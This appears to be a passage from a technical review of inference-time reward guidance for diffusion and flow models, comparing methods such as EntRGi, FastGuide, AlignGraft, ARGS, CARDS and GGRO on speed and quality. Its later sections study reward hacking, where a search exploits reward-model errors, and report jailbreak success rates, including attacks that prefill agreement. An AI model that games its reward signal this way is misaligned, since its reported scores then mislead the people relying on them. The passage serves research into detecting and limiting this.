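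This is cruder than converting text between tokenizers. If the software samples a token that the reward model's vocabulary lacks, the reward model gets an empty vector at that position. Even the shared tokens follow LLaDA's split of the text, which may differ from the splits the reward model was trained on. Best-of-N avoids both problems by passing plain text to the reward model.

Guidance still beat best-of-four. The table shows the highest reward among four answers, without and with EntRGi.

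| Base model | Reward model | Tokens missing | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream-7B | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 2.29 → 3.07 | 2.01 → 2.50 | 4.09 → 4.49 |
| LLaDA-8B | Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 1.77 → 2.80 | 2.29 → 3.19 | 3.90 → 4.85 |
| LLaDA-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 45% | 5.34 → 6.40 | 5.92 → 6.51 | 9.05 → 9.74 |

The first two rows are good evidence of transfer. The same reward model guided two diffusion models without retraining, and its gains were larger on the one with the mismatched tokenizer. The mismatch may still be harmful, because the base models differ in other ways and nobody has tested LLaDA with a matching reward model. The percentages may also overstate the mismatch, because they count vocabulary entries, and common words are probably more likely than rare ones to appear in both vocabularies.

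### Where the time goes

EntRGi outperformed best-of-four but took about twice as long on the same hardware, so best-of-eight would have been a fairer comparison. With one gradient update per step instead of three, EntRGi was about as fast as best-of-four. In a small test of this setting on 32 prompts, its best answer scored slightly higher than best-of-four's with one reward model (2.64 compared with 2.49) and slightly lower with another (1.77 compared with 1.89). Its average answer scored higher with both reward models, so guidance may be most useful when the language model generates only one answer.

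Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, found that a guided answer to an RM-Bench prompt took 18.9 seconds with Dream-7B. Running the diffusion model took 4.9 seconds and running the reward model took 13.6. Each of the 128 steps runs the diffusion model once and the reward model forwards and backwards three times.

The base model also requires a lot of computation. Each new token can change the model's internal state at every position, so an ordinary KV cache doesn't work, and the model processes the whole text again at each step. Unguided generation took 383 trillion operations per answer, while a left-to-right model of the same size, processing each token once, would need about 3 trillion. Guidance raised the total to 1,055 trillion but increased peak memory only from 20.1 to 21.3 gigabytes.

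### Reusing the guidance

FastGuide calculates the guidance once and uses it for up to eight tokens. Thaker and colleagues first tested which parts of the calculation they could reuse. Old guidance did little harm at blanks where the model was confident, which the software fills in first. Old predictions from the diffusion model lowered quality because they don't account for the tokens just added.

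Guidance makes tokens that are filled in at the same time more likely to conflict. Thaker and colleagues looked at the two blanks where the model was most confident, at 64 points during each response, and counted how often filling in one made the proposed token for the other much less likely. This happened an average of 1.04 times per response without guidance and 2.47 times with it. In one example, a guided model that filled in several tokens at once wrote 5² instead of 8² in a distance calculation and got the wrong answer.

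Each round of FastGuide has four steps:

1. The software runs the diffusion model and calculates the guidance once.
2. It picks the eight most confident blanks and fills in the first.
3. For each of the others in turn, it updates the diffusion model's prediction and adds the stored guidance. The update recalculates only a few positions around the latest token and the next blank.
4. It fills in the blank if the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.5, and otherwise leaves it for a later round.

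The table shows the results on JudgeBench. Each of the three methods generated four answers and kept the best. Times are per answer on an A5000 GPU.

| Base model | Method | Seconds | Reward | Judge's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream-7B | Unguided | 10.8 | 1.52 | 3.97 |
| Dream-7B | EntRGi, one token at a time | 37.3 | 2.53 | 4.05 |
| Dream-7B | FastGuide | 9.6 | 2.08 | 4.02 |
| LLaDA-8B | Unguided | 11.8 | 2.65 | 4.05 |
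| LLaDA-8B | EntRGi, one token at a time | 45.3 | 3.23 | 4.08 |
| LLaDA-8B | FastGuide | 10.3 | 2.76 | 4.03 |

FastGuide was 4.4 times as fast as one-token-at-a-time guidance on LLaDA and 3.9 times as fast on Dream. Across both models and all three benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 2.8 to 4.4 times. With an eight-billion-parameter reward model, which makes each guidance calculation slower, the speed-up reached 4.9 times.

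The loss in quality looks small by reward, but the judge's ratings are less favourable. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, slow guidance raised the rating by 0.06 points over unguided best-of-four, and FastGuide did not raise it. Always choosing the most likely token for the later blanks in each round helped a little on the one benchmark where Thaker and colleagues tried it. The shortcut for updating predictions comes from work on unguided generation, so it could also have made the unguided model faster.

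FastGuide also benefits from batching, because an update needs only about 4% of the arithmetic of a full diffusion pass and memory reads limit the update's speed. Generating four responses at a time instead of one cut the time per response from 15.3 to 5.7 seconds.

### Guidance without gradients

Some rewards have no gradient, such as the result of a laboratory simulation. For these, Dou and colleagues draw several drafts and raise the probability of tokens from the better ones. Kim weights each draft by its reward minus the average reward of the others. If three drafts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 6, their weights are −3, −1.5 and 4.5, so the method makes the third draft's tokens more likely and the first draft's less likely.

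This approach needs only the rewards, so the tokenizers would not have to match. But Dou and colleagues and Kim tested their methods on DNA, proteins and molecules rather than answers to users. Kim notes that the estimates are noisier than gradient-based ones.

A trained value function can also guide decoding. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) trained one with 82 million parameters, about 1% of LLaDA's size, on 5,000 responses generated by LLaDA. A guide this small takes little compute to run, but this one was built only for LLaDA, so the result is not evidence that such guides transfer between models.

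### From small to large image and video models

The clearest reuse of one guide across several sizes comes from models that generate images and video. A flow model starts with random noise and turns it into an image in small steps. At each step, it predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the numbers representing the image should change. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, steer a large flow model with two versions of a small one, from before and after preference training. Their method, AlignGraft, is proxy tuning with velocities in place of token scores:

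new velocity = large + w · (tuned − untuned)

The formula follows from multiplying the large model's probability density by the ratio of the small models' densities, raised to the power w. At noise level t, the gradient of a model's log density at a noisy image z is

−(z + (1 − t) · velocity) / t

Multiplying densities adds these gradients. The small models' terms in z cancel, and all three models share the remaining factor, (1 − t)/t, so only the velocities are left.

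Xie and colleagues prove that this is exact at any given noise level. But the ratio at that level reflects how the small model would finish the image, and the large model might finish it differently. A value function taken from another model has the same weakness.

The table shows four transfers, each with a different tuned small model. The two for Stable Diffusion use small models trained on different rewards. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position, and HPS v2.1 is a model that predicts human preferences.

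| Small models → steered model | Measure | Small, tuned | Steered model, unguided | Steered model, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5B) → Large (8B) | GenEval | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5B) → Large (8B) | HPS v2.1 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
| FLUX.1-dev → FLUX.1-Krea (same size) | HPS v2.1 | 0.346 | 0.305 | 0.331 |
| Wan-Fun 1.3B → 14B (video) | HPS v2.1 | 0.278 | 0.229 | 0.284 |

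Guidance recovered most or all of the small model's improvement each time. On GenEval, the small tuned model alone still did slightly better than the guided large model, so the large model is worth steering only for its other strengths, such as image quality. The two FLUX models are the same size but were trained differently from a common starting point, so their result shows that guidance can transfer across differences in training as well as size. The main comparisons don't include a large model trained directly on the same reward, so how much improvement is lost in transfer remains unknown.

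AlignGraft never runs the reward model during generation, but it adds two passes through the small model at every step. Judging by parameter counts, this increases computation by about 19% for the Wan pair and 63% for Stable Diffusion, and triples it for the FLUX pair, whose two models are the same size.

All these transfers stay within a family because the models must share a latent space. An encoder compresses each image's pixels into a smaller set of numbers, and the flow model works on those numbers, with the velocity describing how they change. If two models use different encoders, the same number describes different features of the image, so adding their velocities is meaningless. The models must also use the same text encoders and add noise the same way during training.

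A shared latent space plays the same role for flow models as a shared vocabulary does in proxy tuning, but a mismatch is harder to repair. Two language models with different vocabularies can always use bytes instead. Flow models could in principle exchange finished images as pixels, but the guide has to act on images that are still partly noisy. Xie and colleagues leave transfer between latent spaces to future work.

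## When does guidance make answers worse?

Guidance can make answers worse when the reward model scores some kinds of text too highly and the search is thorough enough to find such text. The reward then rises while quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking. In one test on Qwen3-8B, stronger guidance kept raising the reward, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided model's answers in more than 60% of comparisons. Guidance can also fail without reward hacking, for example when a value function predicts the base model's completions badly. At moderate strength, guidance has still helped models that had already been through alignment training.

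### Why a harder search can backfire

Suppose a response's reward is its true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1 across responses. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has a reward 2.5 above average, but only 1.25 of that is quality. The rest is error, because a response is more likely to come first if the reward model overrates it.

With errors of this kind, a harder search still improves quality, but only by half as much as the reward increases. Answers get worse when the reward model makes rare but large errors, as in the next example, where it badly overrates the rarest kind of response.

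| Kind of response | Share of the base model's output | Reward | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Flawed | 1% | 9 | 2 |

Best-of-N returns a flawed response whenever the base model writes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

| N | Chance of a flawed response | Average reward | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
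| 1 | 1% | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 4% | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 47% | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 8.8 | 2.5 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, so an operator who tracks only the reward can't tell where to stop.

Changing the base model can change the N at which sampling should stop. If another model writes flawed responses 5% of the time and ordinary ones 85%, best-of-16 lowers its average quality from 5.2 to 4.4, even though the same reward model and N improved the first model's responses. Developers train a reward model on text from particular models, and a new base model may have habits that never appeared in that text. Li and colleagues, who developed CARDS, warn that reward hacking can occur on unfamiliar text, but they did not measure it.

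Reward models also differ on which response is best. In a study of reward shaping, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write ten responses to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with several reward models. UltraRM and a Skywork model built on Qwen ordered 40% of pairs differently and gave the same best response for only 20% of prompts, compared with 50% and 10% for random rankings. UltraRM and a Skywork model built on Llama ordered 31% of pairs differently and gave the same best response for 36% of prompts. Some of this reflects different preferences in the training data, but the response a search selects clearly depends a lot on which reward model is used.

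### Where reward and quality diverged

The test on Qwen3-8B used ARGS at four guidance strengths from 0.5 to 2. For each, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 300 guided answers with unguided ones. They saw no hacking at 0.5. At higher strengths the reward kept rising, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%. They distinguish hacking from over-steering, where the text degenerates and the reward drops, so an operator could detect over-steering from the reward alone but not hacking.

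Lin and Zhang found a milder divergence on MMLU-Pro, where each question has a correct answer and no judge model is needed. As they increased N from 2 to 48 in best-of-N with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. In their main test, best-of-64 still answered 52.5% of questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for the unguided model, so the extra search wasted computation but did not make the answers worse than unguided ones.

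It is unclear whether reward hacking explains the safety results for CARDS. With LLaMA-7B, CARDS raised the average reward on HH-RLHF from 5.80 to 8.30 and GPT-4's rating from 5.26 to 6.28 out of 10. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 93%. The drop may be small because CARDS can only accept or reject what the base model writes, and a model that complies with every request probably seldom writes a refusal. The rate also stayed high after fine-tuning, at 94% with DPO and 95% with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used for RLHF.

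The gap between reward and safety is larger for Mistral-7B-Instruct. SafeRLHF is a second set of harmful requests. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Method | Reward | GPT-4's rating | AdvBench attack success | SafeRLHF attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | 5.05 | 7.05 | 71% | 85% |
| Best-of-N | 7.61 | 7.45 | 67% | 88% |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 | 67% | 90% |
| TreeBoN | 9.46 | 7.58 | 75% | 90% |
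| CARDS | 12.49 | 7.65 | 63% | 82% |

Best-of-N, ARGS and TreeBoN all raised the reward and GPT-4's rating, but the model also complied with more SafeRLHF requests. The increases were only six to ten requests out of 200, so they could be due to chance. Still, a much higher reward did not reliably improve safety. It also added little quality, since CARDS scored 3.6 points higher than ARGS on reward but only 0.08 points higher on GPT-4's rating.

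Changing the reward model did more damage. When Li and colleagues used ARGS to guide LLaMA-7B with a three-billion-parameter reward model, GPT-4 rated the answers at 3.49, compared with 5.82 for the original reward model and 5.26 for no guidance. CARDS scored higher with the small reward model, at 5.48. Li and colleagues also noticed that ARGS gave worse answers when the two models had different tokenizers and had to exchange plain text, but they give no figures for this.

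### Why ARGS breaks down in long answers

Xu and colleagues blame the gibberish in ARGS's long answers on scoring partial responses. Length adds to the problem because each token guidance chooses becomes part of the prefix, so one bad choice affects every later token. If guidance derails an answer once per 1,000 tokens on average, it derails 12% of 128-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers.

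Weaker guidance can avoid this. Lin and Zhang ran ARGS on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a guidance weight of 0.5, a third of the weight in the original ARGS experiment, and allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92% on ARC-Challenge and from 44% to 51% on MMLU-Pro. The base model and reward model were also newer, so the lower weight may not be the only reason.

### Staying close to the base model

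Energy-based decoding, the method in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, aims to sample from the target distribution instead of picking the highest reward. The base model writes four responses, and the software starts from the best one. It then cuts the response at a random point, has the base model write a new ending, and replaces the old version with probability

min(1, exp(β · (new score − old score)))

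The score is the difference between the reward and the average of the first four rewards, divided by the standard deviation of those four. Here β multiplies the reward rather than dividing it. At the default β of 3.5, a better version always replaces the old one, a version 0.2 standard deviations worse replaces it half the time, and a version one standard deviation worse replaces it 3% of the time. The rule contains no base-model probabilities because the base model writes each new ending, so likely text is already proposed more often.

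After enough rewrites, this process should produce responses in the proportions given by the target formula. The proof assumes that where a response is cut does not depend on the response itself. However, the algorithm divides each response into 12 blocks, so the possible cuts depend on its length.

The larger problem is that the target is far from the base model. If a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution, the target at β = 3.5 has an average reward 3.5 standard deviations above the base model's. Only about one unguided response in 4,300 scores that high. The KL divergence would be 6.1, compared with at most 1.84 for best-of-16. The default of 12 rewrites will rarely get that far, so the early stop probably does more than the formula to keep the output close to the base model.

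The paper does not plot quality against reward, so it argues for the method's effect on hacking without measuring it. The indirect evidence is reassuring. Accuracy levelled off at 12 rewrites and was highest with 25 starting responses, the most the researchers tried. Replacing an eight-billion-parameter reward model with one of 0.6 billion left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics at 72%, although one would expect a small reward model to be easier to exploit. The main comparison omits best-of-N, so it does not show whether rewriting resists hacking better than plain selection. Energy-based decoding also increased Qwen3-8B-Base's time per question on open-ended tasks from 21 seconds to 415.

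### Reshaping the reward

Staying close to the base model also preserves its faults. Wang and colleagues give the example of a political question to which the base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the reward model returns these same values and β = 1, where β again divides the reward, the target formula raises the neutral answer's probability only to 23%. If the reward model returned 0 and 3 instead, the probability would be 69%, and the average value to the user would rise from 1.23 to 1.69.

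Their method, Stackelberg reward shaping (SRS), chooses such exaggerated rewards systematically. Its name comes from games in which one player commits to a move before the other responds. If rewards must lie between 0 and a bound B, the best choice gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value that the user ends up with, 1.69 in the example. The software estimates it separately for each prompt or, with ARGS, at each token. In practice, SRS uses a smoother version:

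shaped reward = B · σ(α · (r − threshold))

The constant α sets how sharply the reward rises near the threshold.

The bound can limit hacking in two ways. Guidance cannot multiply the odds of one response over another by more than exp(B/β), and an overrated response far above the threshold gains almost nothing over a good one. In the example with flawed responses, ordinary guidance at β = 1 returns a flawed response 25% of the time, and average quality is 5.3. With B = 3 and the sharp threshold, good and flawed responses both get the full reward, so the share of flawed responses drops to 6% and average quality rises to 6.7.

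But the method treats the reward model's score as the user's true preference. With B = 5, the threshold in the example rises to 7.5, above the score of a good response, so only flawed responses get the reward. Their share reaches 60%, and quality falls to 3.3. The threshold can therefore make reward hacking worse, even though a tight bound protects against it.

The experiments support bounding the reward more clearly than they support the full SRS method. When Wang and colleagues capped ARGS's rewards at 2, the hacking on Qwen3-8B disappeared even at high guidance strengths, but that test used a plain cap without SRS. The best SRS settings they list have bounds of 10 to 15, and they ran SRS at a strength chosen to avoid hacking.

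At that strength on HH-RLHF, SRS raised ARGS's average reward from 3.23 to 3.33 with Qwen3-8B and from 1.87 to 2.04 with Llama3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 rated answers produced with SRS at least as good as those from the same method without shaping in 59 to 75% of comparisons. These figures include ties, so an equally good method would also score above 50%, and GPT-4 did not compare SRS with the unguided models. SRS also scored 0.06 to 0.31 points higher than unshaped guidance in three tests judged by a different reward model. The improvement therefore looks real but modest, and these results do not show how well SRS would work with strong guidance.

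### Intervening less

GGRO intervenes only where the base model is uncertain and tries at most eight versions of each segment. On the MMLU-Pro questions where best-of-N peaked and then declined, GGRO's accuracy rose with every increase from one version to eight, and its reward levelled off. Lin and Zhang interpret this as resistance to reward hacking. It could also mean that GGRO had not searched enough to find the reward model's errors. Comparing the two methods at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

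A comparison with SEA, an older method that also uses the reward model's gradient, suggests that limited intervention helps. SEA adjusts the scores at every position in the response, which Lin and Zhang say often makes the text incoherent. On HH-RLHF, SEA lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rating from 8.03 to 7.34 out of 10, while GGRO raised it to 8.75. On a smaller Llama model, SEA reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 30.7%.

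### Does guidance still help aligned models?

Lin and Zhang guided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had both already gone through alignment training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers when an attacker had begun the answer with a phrase of agreement, and the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro.

| Method | 8B: harmful | 8B: correct | 3B: harmful | 3B: correct |
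| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | 54.0 | 44.1 | 67.8 | 39.5 |
| ARGS | 43.1 | 51.4 | 64.8 | 37.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 47.1 | 53.2 | 68.6 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 44.2 |
| CARDS | 35.6 | 50.3 | 60.5 | 40.1 |
| GGRO | 26.2 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 44.6 |

Every method helped the larger model on both tests. Most gains on the smaller model were weaker, and ARGS made its answers to MMLU-Pro slightly worse. The smaller model also had a weaker reward model, so its size or the reward model could be responsible. Part of the gain on MMLU-Pro may come from generating many answers. A majority vote among 64 answers would help check this because it needs no reward model, but Lin and Zhang did not test one.

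Guidance did not make the larger model refuse more harmless questions. The model refused 6.0% of them without guidance, 3.6% under GGRO and 0.4% under best-of-64. Under GGRO, for example, it refused a question asking for Minnie Mouse's home address, which it answered under best-of-64.

Without guidance, Qwen3-8B resisted the same attack better than Llama, giving harmful answers to 25 of 100 requests. GGRO reduced that to 11 and best-of-64 to 14. The proportional reduction under GGRO was about the same as for Llama, but there were fewer harmful answers to prevent. The smaller gains from MRGD on Llama 3.2 Vision fit the same pattern.

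A guidance method can also fail on one aligned model after working on another, even when its guide is retrained for each. Wang and colleagues trained a value function for Controlled Decoding on each base model's own responses. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the reward fell even at low guidance strengths. With UltraRM as the reward model, the best gain was 0.06 points, and neither doubling the training data nor changing the network design helped. ARGS, which uses the reward model directly, raised the same Llama model's reward from −0.24 to 1.87. Reward hacking does not explain the value function's failure, because the reward it was trained on rose little or not at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that the value function failed to generalise to new prompts.

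### What long reasoning adds to the cost

Lin and Zhang capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and the energy-based decoding experiments capped them at 3,072. Reasoning models can write 10,000 tokens or more before they answer, so these results are weak evidence of how guidance affects their answers, though its costs are easier to predict.

Computing time rises at least in proportion to answer length for methods that search throughout the answer. Between the short HH-RLHF answers and the longer MMLU-Pro ones, it grew 6.9-fold for ARGS, 6.4-fold for best-of-64 and 5.7-fold for CARDS. GGRO's time grew only 1.5-fold, partly because Lin and Zhang let it intervene less often on the longer task.

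Memory use also rises. The KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes up 1.3 gigabytes for a 10,000-token answer, so best-of-64 would need 84 gigabytes to write 64 such answers at once, about five times the size of the model's weights. Smaller batches would need less memory but more time.

Without a cached prefix, the computation needed for scoring grows even faster with response length. If a reward model processes the whole response again after every 32 tokens, it handles about 17,000 tokens in total for a 1,024-token response and 1.6 million for one ten times as long.
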